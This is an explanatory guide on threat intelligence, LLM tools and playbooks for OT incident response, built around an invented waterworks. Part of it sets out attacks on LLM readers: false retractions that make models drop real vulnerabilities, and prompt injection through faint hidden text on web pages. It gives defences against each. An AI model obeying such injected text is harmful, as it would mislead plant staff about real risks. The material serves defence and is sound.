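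Current models write far better than earlier ones, and the models that read reports are also easy to mislead. Qian tested whether models would add false vulnerabilities, and also whether one sentence could make them drop a true one. After a false retraction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out the true vulnerability in 34.1% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 76.2%. An attacker could use a false retraction to keep a real vulnerability off a plant's list. A majority vote over repeated runs still included the true vulnerability, so rerunning the tool may help against false retractions, although it did little against false additions. Qian wrote the sentences for the experiment, so the results don't show how often real attackers try this or succeed.

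The best defence against a planted report is a second source with its own evidence. Several matching reports are not enough, because one attacker can publish them all. The analyst should get official warnings from the agency's own website instead of following a link, and call manufacturers on a number the plant already has. The control engineer should confirm a reported flaw with the manufacturer before anyone disables a protection because of it.

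Shared feeds of indicators have a different weakness, since software may load them without anyone reading them. Suppose an attacker adds the address of the waterworks' remote pumping station to a public list of hostile addresses. If the firewall blocks everything on the list, the attacker has cut off the station without breaking in. Several precautions limit the damage:

- For the first few weeks, a new feed only raises alerts and cannot block anything.
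- The control engineer keeps a list of connections that no feed may block.
- The software stops and asks for review if a feed suddenly adds far more entries than usual.
- Each entry keeps a record of its origin, so staff can withdraw everything from a bad feed at once.

An LLM may also treat text in a document as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. CISA and ASD's ACSC list it among the risks of AI in OT. For example, a web page could include an instruction, in text too faint for a person to notice, to leave out a particular product or call the report harmless. An analyst who opens the original page may still miss the instruction, because the model also reads text that is hidden on the displayed page.

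Plants can reduce the difference between what the analyst sees and what the model reads by converting each document to plain text and giving both the same version. A fixed output form also helps, since a field for vulnerability identifiers has no room for a new instruction. But a hidden instruction could still make the model leave out an identifier, and filters will miss some attempts. The model that reads outside documents should therefore have no tools and no access to the plant's network diagrams. A separate program can compare its output with the asset list, so that a successful hidden instruction can at most produce a wrong entry for a person to check.

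### When to warn before the check is finished

The order of the steps makes a large difference to how long the check takes. In the example with 15 vulnerabilities, suppose the analyst needs three minutes to find and read each passage, then 15 minutes to examine the sources and evidence for each of the four that remain. The control engineer needs half an hour for each of the last two. The whole check takes 2 hours 45 minutes, including one hour of the engineer's time. If the engineer had started with all 15, the engineer's work alone would have taken seven and a half hours.

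A narrow warning can justify doing the checks in a different order. If it names only one controller, which the plant has never owned, the control engineer can say so within a minute, and nobody needs to look for a second source.

Reviewing only part of the output also saves time, but carries some risk. Qian simulated an analyst who looked at only the 20% of extracted vulnerabilities that had reappeared most consistently in repeated runs. That 20% contained 96% of the correct ones. The same shortcut failed for names of attacker groups, where many of the most consistent results were wrong. The simulation did not measure people's working time, and a cut-off that suited one collection of reports did not suit another. A plant that uses this shortcut should also check a random sample of the rest.

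Sometimes nearly three hours is too long to wait for a full check. A provisional warning should go out before the check is complete if the claim would be urgent if true and the suggested response would cause little disruption, be easy to reverse and stay well away from the controllers. Burlington Electric's decision to isolate the laptop meets that test. The match turned out to be weak evidence, but the precaution caused little disruption and did not affect the power supply. No one should change a PLC's program on the basis of an unchecked report. If the plant's own readings show that something is wrong, staff should follow the playbook for those readings and return to the report later.

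At the waterworks, the analyst might tell the control room at 14:10 that an unconfirmed report describes attacks through contractors' connections. The analyst would ask operators to report any unexpected connection to the dosing PLC, tell them not to change any settings in response to the report, name the person checking it, and promise an update by 17:00. If the analyst sends such messages every day, operators will probably stop reading them, so the plant should track how many it sends and how many prove correct.

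Official warnings also change as evidence arrives. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) reports that CISA issued its warning about Iran-linked attacks on PLCs in April 2026 and updated it in July. State officials called Iranian involvement in the Minnesota attacks "likely" but did not name a group. A plant that copied the April version into its records would need to notice the July update.

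Readers may treat a warning as fact even when it is labelled provisional. The Illinois centre meant its note as initial, inconclusive reporting, according to the Associated Press, but the title presented an intrusion as fact. The analyst should state the uncertainty in the title and first sentence, where it is more likely to survive when someone forwards the message or an AI tool summarises it. ICS-CERT published its correction 13 days after the note, by which time the false version had spread widely. The analyst should therefore keep a list of everyone who received a provisional warning and send them all any correction under the same title.

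## Writing intelligence into a prepared playbook

A checked report helps in an incident only if it has already changed what staff watch for or what they do. The change is usually a few lines in a playbook. A new line about what to watch for can be added the same day, but one about what to do to a controller needs an engineer and a test.

### The ten parts of an OT playbook

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) accept in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that nobody can write a detailed procedure for every incident, and suggest starting with the most common types. Their advice covers most kinds of organisation, while NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* covers the performance, reliability and safety requirements specific to OT. A playbook consistent with both documents needs ten parts.

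| Part | What it records | Why the plant needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that starts the playbook | Every shift starts at the same point |
| Evidence required | What someone confirms before the first step | Most alarms are false |
| Process conditions | What the plant must be doing for a step to be safe | Stopping a pump may be harmless with a full tank and dangerous with an empty one |
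| Steps | Actions in order, with exact device names | People under pressure misread vague instructions |
| Owner | Who carries out each step | Two people may each assume the other has done it |
| Approver | Who may permit or refuse each step, and a deputy | Nobody has to argue about authority at two in the morning |
| Safe state | The condition to which staff bring the process if the response goes wrong | "Off" is not safe for every pump |
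| Way back | How staff undo each step and restart | A step that is hard to undo needs stronger evidence |
| Stopping conditions | Readings or events at which staff abandon a step | A response can do more harm than the attack |
| Expiry | The date or event after which an entry lapses | Attackers change their tools, and engineers change controllers |

Some of these parts look like paperwork until responders need them in an incident. Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) rehearsed prepared responses on a small laboratory production line for *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft NIST guide for manufacturers. In one simulated attack, an infected USB drive put a hostile message on an operator screen. The line kept running, but the operator could no longer start or stop it from that screen.

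The response plan already covered this kind of failure and, at moderate severity, authorised the operator to shut down the affected unit. The conveyor stopped, but every computer stayed on, including the one showing the hostile message. An operator who took "shut down" to mean switching everything off might have destroyed evidence.

The operator then unplugged the cable between the control network and the business network, and an engineer disconnected the screen. The team isolated more machines and scanned for the malicious file after a safety officer confirmed that they foresaw no safety impact. To recover, staff fitted a spare screen, restored its program from a checked backup and tested the equipment. Operators restarted the line from printed procedures while engineers and analysts watched. The line stayed cut off from the business network until the two infected computers had clean software.

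The rehearsal had advantages a real plant may lack. Powell and colleagues assumed the system owner had approved the response in advance, after an impact analysis, and the hostile message made the attack obvious. The rehearsal shows how the parts fit together, but it did not test how well staff would cope with an ambiguous alarm.

### What to look for and what to do

Analysts can quickly update a playbook's trigger and required evidence in response to new intelligence. A poor search wastes some of the analyst's time, but deleting it ends the problem. Changes to process conditions, steps, safe states, rollback procedures and stopping conditions need engineering review and a test off the live plant, because a mistake in any of them can affect the water. Owners and approvers can also change within a day, provided that the managers concerned agree and the new people know their duties.

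Two kinds of "looking" still need an engineer. One is any search that sends messages to controllers or installs software on the machines that program them, since old equipment may fail under unexpected traffic. The other is a trigger connected to an automatic action. If software closes the contractor's connection whenever a trigger fires, widening the trigger means the connection will be closed in more situations. A new trigger should only raise an alert until someone has seen how often it fires.

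A more sensitive trigger can also make an old step dangerous, so whoever edits the trigger has to read the steps below it. Suppose one step in a playbook is to disconnect the dosing PLC, and the playbook's trigger has fired once in three years. If a new trigger fires twice a month, staff may disconnect the PLC many times before anyone reviews that step.

Sometimes a warning seems too urgent to wait for the review. The safest course is then usually to apply an approved step sooner or more widely, for example by closing the contractor's connection for a day. Nelson and colleagues suggest classifying containment measures by how long they should last, for example as an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks, or a permanent solution. An emergency measure is less likely to stay in place through neglect if the playbook gives a removal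 time. If the plant needs a new step at once, it should follow the emergency change procedure that Powell and colleagues want organisations to document during planning.

The waterworks uses two-part version numbers to separate quick edits from slow ones. A change to what staff look for moves the playbook from version 3.0 to 3.1, while a change to what they do moves it from 3.0 to 4.0. Each changed line lists its source, the person who checked it, and any test result. If the agencies later withdraw a claim, the analyst can find every line based on it. The shift supervisor replaces the printed copy in the control room on the day of each change, because staff may lose access to the electronic copy during an attack.

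The AI tool can propose edits to a playbook, but it should not be able to save them. A SOAR platform runs playbooks automatically, so a saved edit can change what software does minutes later.

### The August advisory

In August, the waterworks received *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. According to the agencies, attackers were using AI to write scripts that use Snap7, a freely available library for communicating with Siemens controllers. The scripts are disguised as monitoring tools but can read and write a controller's memory, configuration and ladder logic, the program that runs the process. The attackers exploit weak or default credentials on exposed controllers.

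The advisory lists five controller families, the S7-200, 300, 400, 1200 and 1500, including safety versions of the 1500. The most targeted US sectors are critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies judge that the activity is probably persistent reconnaissance, meant to develop the attackers' abilities and prepare them to disrupt plants later. They report reads from and writes to data blocks, the areas of memory that hold values such as set points, but do not describe any plant that the scripts have stopped or damaged.

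The attackers used AI to write their scripts, while the waterworks uses it only to extract facts from the agencies' advisory and match them to the asset list. Neither use makes the advisory AI-generated, although a summary of it by the waterworks' tool would be.

The two follow-up notices add little independent evidence. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) passed the warning to water utilities the next day, and a press release from NSA (2026) summarised it. Both repeat the caution that attackers are also targeting PLCs from other manufacturers, so a works with mixed equipment shouldn't limit its new triggers to Siemens.

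The advisory's detection advice describes behaviour, such as write operations outside change windows, connections from machines that are not engineering workstations, and one machine trying a series of addresses on port 102, where S7 controllers receive messages. The plant has to work out what counts as normal before it can use this advice. The advisory does not list hostile addresses or file fingerprints.

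### Twelve controllers at the waterworks

The invented waterworks has 12 S7 controllers: one for chlorine dosing, one at the intake, four on the filters, four on the main pumps and two at remote pumping stations. Its AI tool matches 11 of them to the advisory. It misses the chlorine dosing controller, which the asset list identifies only by building and order number, so the control engineer adds it by hand.

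Next, the analyst and the engineer list every machine that has a good reason to use port 102:

- Two engineering workstations load programs and change settings, normally during a change window on Tuesday mornings.
- The control-room server reads all 12 controllers and writes the operators' set points.
- The database of past readings only reads.
- The intake PLC sends its flow reading to the dosing PLC.
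- The contractor reaches the dosing PLC through a gateway, by appointment.

Taken literally, the advice about machines that are not engineering workstations would flag the control-room server all day. The advice about writes has a similar problem. Suppose that, of the works' 20,000 legitimate writes a year, 19,600 are operators' changes through the control-room server and 400 come from engineers. The change window lasts three of the week's 168 hours. If the operators' writes are spread evenly, the number that fall outside the window is:

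19,600 × 165 ÷ 168 = 19,250 a year

With another 20 urgent writes by engineers, the rule would raise about 53 alerts a day. The analyst therefore exempts changes to listed set points that come from the control-room server and stay within a fixed range, which leaves roughly 20 alerts a year. An intruder who took over the server could then change a set point within the range without raising this alert, so the engineer should choose a range in which every value is safe.

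A list of approved machines also can't flag misuse of a machine that is on it. In a laboratory scenario of unauthorised commands to a Siemens PLC, by Powell and colleagues, an alert showed an engineering workstation connecting to the controller. A rule that looked only for unfamiliar machines would have missed that connection. Checking engineers' writes against work orders can catch some of this misuse, and NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend looking for configuration changes that lack a work order.

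The advisory's protective measures also need to be checked against the local system. The agencies tell owners to block port 102 entirely at the outer firewall. At the waterworks, the control-room server uses port 102 through that firewall to control the two remote pumping stations. Blocking the port would cut the stations off, so the engineer has to move that traffic to a private link first.

### Old and new entries

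The works' existing playbook covered "suspicious activity on a controller" in a few vague lines. The table shows the old entries beside the new ones. Its steps cover only the dosing PLC, so the other controllers need their own.

| Part | Version 3.0 | New entry | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An operator reports something odd | A write outside the change window, unless exempt; a port 102 connection from a machine not on the list; one machine trying port 102 on several addresses | 20 August, version 3.1 |
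| Evidence required | None stated | Log entry with source, time and controller; no matching work order; a call to the person who uses the source machine | 20 August, version 3.1 |
| Process conditions | "Process stable" | To stop dosing: treated-water tank at least 67% full, and the flow to the tank can stop too | 10 September, version 4.0 |
| Steps | Disconnect the controller; restore the latest backup | 1. Close the contractor's access. 2. Send an operator to the dosing pump. 3. Compare the PLC's program with the approved copy. 4. If they differ or writes continue, fix the intake flow, then disconnect the PLC or stop dosing | 10 September, version 4.0 |
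| Owner | "IT" | Analyst for step 1, operator for step 2, control engineer for steps 3 and 4 | 10 September, version 4.0 |
| Approver | Duty manager | Incident lead for step 1; shift supervisor for the rest, with a named deputy | 10 September, version 4.0 |
| Safe state | "Pumps off" | Dosing pump and flow to the tank off; town supplied from the tank | 10 September, version 4.0 |
| Way back | Restore the latest backup | Load the approved program; check its speed limit and the high-chlorine cut-out; confirm chlorine with a hand test before reopening the flow | 10 September, version 4.0 |
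| Stopping conditions | None | Begin the restart when the tank falls to 50%; call the supervisor if the operator loses control at the pump | 10 September, version 4.0 |
| Expiry | None | Triggers lapse on 19 November unless renewed; steps lapse when the PLC's program changes, or after a year | Same date as the entry |

Between 20 August and 10 September, the new triggers led only to a phone call and, if the call did not explain the activity, to closing the contractor's access, a step the works had already approved. Staff did not use the old instruction to disconnect a controller, because the engineer had doubts about it.

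The new triggers also distinguish between reading a controller's data and writing to it. Reconnaissance may leave only unexpected reads, which are a reason to close a connection and save the logs but a poor reason to stop a pump. If someone has written to the controller, the engineer needs to compare its program with the approved copy, because the controller may be running altered instructions even if the process looks normal.

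The tank levels come from a short calculation. The tank holds 3,000 cubic metres, the town uses up to 500 an hour, and the works keeps 1,000 in reserve for firefighting. Staff expect to need one hour to investigate and one to restart:

- needed at the start: 1,000 + 2 × 500 = 2,000 cubic metres, or 67% of the tank
- needed when the restart begins: 1,000 + 1 × 500 = 1,500 cubic metres, or 50%

An LLM could do this arithmetic easily. It couldn't find the firefighting reserve in a threat report, because that number belongs to the town.

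### The test off the live plant

To test the steps, the control engineer sets up a spare controller with the same model, firmware and program as the dosing PLC. Simple electronics imitate the chlorine analyser and the flow signal. The engineer then unplugs the network cable and watches the controller's pump output.

The spare keeps using the last flow reading it received, which would cause an overdose if the real flow fell. The new entry therefore requires staff to hold the intake flow constant before they disconnect the PLC. The test also shows that loading and checking the approved program takes 40 minutes, within the hour allowed for a restart.

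A bench cannot reproduce a sticking valve or an operator who has never used the pump's local controls, so the works tests for these problems at the next planned outage. The firmware updates in the advisory also need testing. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA want critical patches installed as soon as possible, but they tell owners to test every update in a development environment first. The analyst can therefore start watching for an exploited flaw immediately, while the patch may have to wait for a test and an outage.

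### What STIX and CACAO add

Two formats from the standards body OASIS let software exchange threat intelligence and response playbooks. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) describes threats. An entry can hold a pattern to search for, the period when that pattern is valid, and links to an attacker's methods. CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) sets out a playbook as connected steps, with conditions, a branch for when a step fails, and the person or device that carries out each step. A step can be an instruction to a person instead of a command to a machine.

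Both formats record when an entry changed and let its publisher revoke it, which makes corrections easier to pass on. CACAO also supports digital signatures, so a plant can detect if someone altered a playbook in transit. But software can only check that the file is complete and comes from the right publisher. A signed playbook from another utility could still include a step to stop dosing at a tank level that is unsafe here. The works should import the playbook disabled and review it as it would any other change to the steps.

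### Response plans drafted by an LLM

An LLM can draft the steps as well as extract the intelligence. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a tool that turns security logs into a response plan. The 2026 agent by Gao and colleagues, on which Hammar also worked, has a similar design and uses a model of the same size. The earlier tool is useful here because the researchers measured what each part contributed.

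The first part is fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, for which the researchers used 68,000 examples of incident information paired with correct answers and the reasoning behind them. The second is retrieval, in which the tool takes details such as vulnerability identifiers from the logs, looks them up in a threat-intelligence service, and adds what it finds to the prompt. In the researchers' example, the retrieved text lets the model suggest the specific remedy for a new vulnerability, when a model that has no information about it could only suggest isolating the computer.

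In the third part, planning, the model drafts three actions at each stage and keeps the one with the shortest predicted recovery, as the later agent does. This is meant to filter out hallucinated actions, which the researchers define as actions that don't bring recovery closer. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of being useless, the chance that all three are useless is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

The model still has to recognise the useful draft. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will if at least one draft is useful and

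δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest improvement that any useful action makes. J is the longest expected recovery, and J′ is the longest the model predicts. The error in the model's predictions is η, which runs from 0 to 2. The proof also assumes enough simulations to give accurate averages. If J and J′ are both 10 steps and every useful action saves at least one step, η has to be below 1 ÷ 220, or about 0.005, so the predictions must be almost perfect. In the researchers' own test, hallucinations fell more slowly than the theory predicts as the number of drafts increased. The researchers concluded that the conditions had not fully held.

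For the main test, the researchers used logs from 25 incidents in four public collections, plus five false alarms. They again measured recovery time by the number of actions, with a penalty for unnecessary steps.

| System | Average recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 13.5 | 3.0% |
| Without retrieval | 14.7 | 4.1% |
| Without planning | 20.9 | 7.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.7 | 12.6% |
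| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.3 | 4.2% |

The headline claim of up to 22% faster recovery matches the comparison with o3. The gain was 17% against Gemini 2.5, the best of the general models. o3 was slightly faster than the tool on one of the four collections, though by less than the normal variation between runs.

Many of the actions were still wasteful. The paper gives "ineffective actions" as 8.4% for the full tool, but the figure in every row is about five less than the recovery time. These figures therefore look like counts of units, not percentages. If so, more than half of the tool's average recovery time came from ineffective actions.

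Retrieval, the part that uses threat intelligence, made the least difference. The test may understate its value, because the collections date from 2014 to 2024 and the model may already have known about the attacks. For a campaign that began last week, the model would depend more on retrieval, and an attacker would gain more by planting a false report where the tool will find it.

All the test logs came from Windows and Linux computers, none from PLCs, and no security staff used the tool during the test. Hammar and colleagues say that in most cases a person should validate the tool's actions before anyone carries them out. They see the tool as better than ordinary playbooks in that it doesn't need experts to configure it, but in a waterworks those experts supply the tank level and the safe state.

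### Finding what a fluent draft leaves out

The tool measures progress by the same six yes-or-no questions as the later agent, and none of them covers the physical process. Checking the tank before stopping a pump would change none of the six answers, so it counts as a hallucinated action under the researchers' definition. The planning step would tend to discard the check in favour of a shorter plan. A general-purpose LLM has no such rule, but its training data probably covers office incidents far more than chlorine dosing, and its prompt may not include the tank level.

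Suppose an LLM drafts this plan for an altered dosing PLC:

1. Disconnect the PLC from the network.
2. Save its program as evidence.
3. Restore the last clean backup.
4. Change all passwords.
5. Reconnect the PLC and monitor it.

The plan is clear and every step has a sensible purpose, but it does not mention the tank, the intake flow, or an operator at the pump, and it does not address whether the backup includes the dosing pump's speed limit. A reviewer who checked each sentence for errors could find none and still miss these omissions.

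The control engineer should write down the process conditions before reading the draft, because people who have read a complete-looking plan tend to correct its wording and forget to ask what it lacks. The engineer then copies the draft into the ten-part form. In this case, its steps fill one row and part of another, and the rows for process conditions, safe state and stopping conditions stay blank.

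After that, the engineer and an operator go through the plan one step at a time. For each step, they ask what every connected device will do over the next ten minutes, and which reading would show that they were wrong. They repeat this for a difficult moment, such as half past six in the morning with the tank at 40%. At the first step, the operator would probably ask how the dosing PLC will get the flow reading once someone has disconnected it, which they can find out from the bench test.

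Giving the LLM the ten-part form makes omissions less likely but harder to see. The tool will probably fill in every row, and it may do so with a vague instruction such as "ensure the process is stable" or an invented tank level of 50%. The reviewer should ask which instrument shows that the process is stable, what the reading should be, and who worked out the number. It is safer if the engineer enters the process conditions, safe states and limits first, and the LLM drafts only the wording around them.

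## Approving and carrying out a step during an incident

The dosing playbook lists which steps the waterworks may take and who approves each one. During an incident, staff still have to find out what is happening to the water and whether a particular step would help. The invented incident below takes place on an October night with all five roles staffed on site, which many utilities could not manage.

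### From the alert to the stopped pump

An intruder has stolen a contractor's password. At 02:02 they use the contractor's gateway to alter one line of the dosing PLC's program, so that it uses a fixed chlorine reading of 0.9 mg/L instead of the analyser's measurement. Because this reading is below the set point of 1.0 mg/L, the PLC keeps speeding up the pump.

| Time | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
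| 02:03 | Monitoring software | Raises an alert about a write outside the change window |
| 02:04 | AI tool | Matches the alert to the dosing playbook and drafts a request to close the contractor's access |
| 02:05 | Security analyst | Opens the log, finds no work order and phones the contractor, who has not logged in |
| 02:11 | Incident lead | Approves closing the access |
| 02:12 | Security analyst | Closes it and confirms that a test connection fails |
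| 02:13 | Shift supervisor | Sends an operator to the pump with a chlorine test kit |
| 02:16 | Operator | Measures 1.7 mg/L, and 1.9 four minutes later |
| 02:23 | Control engineer | Finds that the PLC's program differs from the approved copy |
| 02:24 | Control engineer and analyst | Ask the supervisor for permission to stop dosing |
| 02:27 | Shift supervisor | Approves |
| 02:30 | Operator | Stops the pump at its own panel and shuts the valve to the treated-water tank |
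| 02:34 | Operator | Confirms the stop on instruments that don't depend on the PLC |

The analyst's check adds information the AI tool could not supply. The log shows dozens of read requests in the two seconds before the write, and NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA list connection patterns that look like automated scripts as a warning sign. The contractor's own monitoring software might produce the same pattern, but the phone call rules that out.

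The engineer looks for readings that don't fit together. The control-room screen shows chlorine steady at 0.9, which looks harmless, but the pump has sped up from 40% to about 50% in ten minutes while the flow of water has stayed the same. Either the river water has started using up more chlorine or the reading is false. If the water were the cause, a hand test would also give about 0.9, but it gives 1.7, so the reading is false.

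At 02:11, the evidence justified closing the contractor's access but not stopping the pump, because nobody had yet measured the water. Once the engineer had found the altered program, disconnecting the PLC would only have left that program running where operators could not see it.

After the stop, the screen shows the pump at zero, but that signal comes from the PLC that the intruder altered. The operator therefore watches the gauge on the chlorine stock tank, where the level has stopped falling, and reads a mechanical flow meter on the pipe to the treated-water tank. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that attackers in a separate campaign against PLCs manipulated the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic.

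### What the approval request shows

The shift supervisor has a few minutes to decide and has not seen the logs, so the request has to fit on one screen, with seven entries.

| Entry | Request sent at 02:24 |
|---|---|
| Proposed step | Hold the intake flow steady, stop the dosing pump at its panel, shut the valve to the tank |
| Evidence and sources | Write at 02:02 without a work order (gateway log); chlorine at 1.7, then 1.9 mg/L (operator's hand tests); altered program (engineer's comparison) |
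| Contrary evidence | The screen shows a steady 0.9 mg/L; no further writes since 02:12 |
| Effect on the process | The works stops producing treated water; the town draws on 2,000 cubic metres in the tank |
| Way back | Load the approved program (40 minutes with checks), then test by hand before reopening the flow |
| Time left | 18 minutes until the high-chlorine cut-out acts |
| If nobody does anything | The cut-out stops the pump but not the water, so under-treated water enters the tank |

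The time left is calculated from the hand tests. Chlorine rose by 0.2 mg/L in four minutes, or 0.05 mg/L a minute. At that rate it would rise from 1.9 mg/L at 02:20 to the cut-out's limit of 3.0 mg/L at 02:42, 22 minutes later. A deadline based on the process is more useful to an approver than a label such as "critical". It also shows the supervisor that there is time to ask a question. The supervisor asks for the tank level from the mechanical gauge, because the playbook allows dosing to stop only if the tank holds at least 2,000 cubic metres.

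An AI tool can fill in most of the request, but people should check the entries for evidence and contrary evidence with particular care. The tool's first draft listed the August advisory as evidence of an attack. The analyst moved it to a background note because it shows that such attacks happen but doesn't help identify who sent this write. A tool asked to support a proposal may also leave the contrary evidence entry blank. "None found" is acceptable there only if the request also lists where somebody looked.

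### When nobody answers

Silence should never count as approval for a control-system change. The works sets a time limit for each approver. If the supervisor has not answered within three minutes, the request goes to the named deputy, and the log records the missed call. The AI tool's authority stays the same while it waits for an answer.

The works has decided in advance that the analyst may close the contractor's access after five minutes without an answer, because reopening it is easy. Stopping the pump needs a different fallback. The operator standing beside it may stop it and shut the valve if a hand test shows more than 2.5 mg/L of chlorine. On this night that would happen at 02:32, ten minutes before the cut-out. The permission depends only on the chlorine level, so the operator does not have to judge whether there is an intruder.

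A utility where one person holds several roles can use the same arrangement with an outside deputy, such as a manager at a neighbouring works. The deputy needs to know the playbook beforehand and be able to receive the seven entries by phone.

### A recommendation that the process contradicts

Suppose a similar alert arrives a week later, with the tank at 55%. The AI tool detects a write to a memory area labelled "dosing parameters", infers that an attacker has raised the set point to 3.0 mg/L, and recommends stopping the pump at once. Its explanation is clear and cites the right log entry.

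The engineer works out what the plant would look like if the tool were right. The works treats 250 cubic metres an hour at a dose of 2 mg/L, half of which the water uses up:

- chlorine needed in normal running: 250,000 litres × 2 mg = 500 grams an hour
- stock solution at 100 grams a litre: 5 litres an hour
- stock solution with the set point at 3.0 mg/L: 10 litres an hour

Twenty minutes after the write, the stock tank should therefore have fallen by about 3.3 litres, but it has fallen by 1.7, as on any other night. The pump is still at 40% and two hand tests give 1.0 mg/L, so the water is not being overdosed.

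The write turned out to have reset the pump's running-hours counter. The contractor's visit was scheduled, but somebody had filed the work order under the intake PLC. Following the recommendation would have stopped treatment with 1,650 cubic metres in the tank. The level would have reached the playbook's restart point in 36 minutes, but a restart takes an hour.

The supervisor refuses to approve the stop because the readings rule out an overdose. An intrusion is still possible, since changes to a program can take effect later. The contractor's access therefore stays closed until the contractor confirms the job, and the engineer still compares the program with the approved copy.

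### Eight hours of water, two hours to investigate

In the first incident, the works stops treating water at 02:30 with 2,000 cubic metres in the tank. The town uses 250 an hour at night. That gives eight hours of supply, but two earlier limits apply:

- tank empty: 2,000 ÷ 250 = 8 hours, at 10:30
- firefighting reserve of 1,000 reached: 1,000 ÷ 250 = 4 hours, at 06:30
- restart due under the playbook, at 1,500: 500 ÷ 250 = 2 hours, at 04:30

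Even these times are too long once demand rises after dawn. If demand doubles to 500 cubic metres an hour at 06:00, the tank holds 1,125 cubic metres at that point, reaches the reserve at 06:15 and is empty by 08:15, after five and three-quarter hours instead of the headline eight. If a restart begins at 04:30 and takes an hour, the tank still holds 1,250 cubic metres when it finishes, 45 minutes before the level would reach the reserve.

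Running the tank dry could contaminate the water supply as well as inconvenience people. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert issued on 30 July, warns that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

The engineer spends the two hours checking the other 11 controllers and restoring the dosing program. According to the alert, turning a controller's key switch to its run position locks in whatever program the controller holds, so the engineer has to check the program first. The FBI and EPA also tell owners to verify that a backup contains no malicious logic before loading it.

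If the program isn't ready at 04:30, the operator can restart treatment and dose by hand. At a steady flow, a pump speed of 40% gives the right dose, and hand tests confirm it. If the works doubles its flow for the morning, the operator has to double the pump speed at the same time.

### When approval is too slow

The pump was stopped 28 minutes after the write, which was fast enough because chlorine would have taken 40 minutes to reach the cut-out. A plant can make the same comparison for any hazard by adding up the time to notice it, check it, decide, act and see the process respond. If the total is longer than the process takes to become dangerous, the plant cannot rely on human approval for protection.

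A steam turbine in a power station is an extreme case. If its generator suddenly loses its load while steam keeps flowing, the rotor can speed up by about 10% in the first second, roughly the increase at which overspeed protection acts. An analyst couldn't open a log in that time, so the tested safety system has to close the steam valves by itself.

Intelligence can still be useful at such a plant if it arrives earlier. If a checked report suggests that attackers may have reached the overspeed protection, the approver can order a controlled shutdown while the ordinary controls still work. Waiting for proof would mean relying on protection that might fail when it is needed.

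### Five responses compared

Staff at the waterworks handle most incidents with one or more of five responses. They usually start with the least disruptive one that deals with the danger.

| Response | Preferable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | There are unexpected reads but no writes, and independent readings are normal | An intruder may use the time to go further |
| Close remote access | The suspicious activity comes from outside and the process doesn't need the connection | It does not remove an intruder who is already inside |
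| Isolate a network segment | The intruder is in one part of the network and the rest can run without it | Controllers may lose readings they depend on |
| Run by hand | Staff no longer trust the controller, but the equipment works and there are enough people | It is tiring and slower to correct mistakes |
| Shut down in a controlled way | Staff can't otherwise keep the process within safe limits, or stored supply covers the stop | Supply ends when the store does, and restarting carries its own risks |

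Watching without acting is the right choice more often than it seems during an alarm, provided that someone sets a time to check again and specifies which reading would end the wait. It is a poor choice after an unexplained write to a controller, because the next change may come at a worse moment.

Recent official advice puts more weight on isolation. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that CISA and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts published guidance on 28 July on separating essential OT from other networks. CISA wants owners to plan how to keep services running while those systems are isolated, by hand or through an alternative control system. But in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security company,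 objects that some old systems cannot be isolated without serious operational problems. Both positions support testing the separation before an incident, so that a plant does not first discover hidden connections during an attack.

Choosing between running by hand and shutting down is harder. At the waterworks, the tank makes a short shutdown safe, so the supervisor could shut down while the engineer worked. With the tank at 55%, dosing by hand would have been better even in a real attack.

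### Minnesota, July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state's technology agency, Minnesota IT Services, confirmed malicious activity at each, but this did not mean that every community's water service was disrupted (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*).

The attackers in Minnesota probably locked operators out of their equipment, though officials have not said so. According to the FBI and EPA, attackers reached Rockwell Automation MicroLogix controllers over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, but the agencies' alert did not identify the states. Minnesota's agency told The Hacker News that its incidents resembled activity seen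 elsewhere but declined to give technical details.

In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, an operator found on the Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The city announced at about 9:30 that the plant was offline "for an unknown reason", according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). The city asked residents to limit their water use and supplied them from the water tower. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump.

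Accounts differ on who took the plant offline. McLaughlin writes that crews did so while investigating, but the city said the attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped the well and the plant. Both may be true, at different points in the incident. Either way, Braham asked people to save water before it knew it was under attack. A stopped pump and a limited supply in the tower were reason enough, and a report about Iranian hackers would not have changed that decision.

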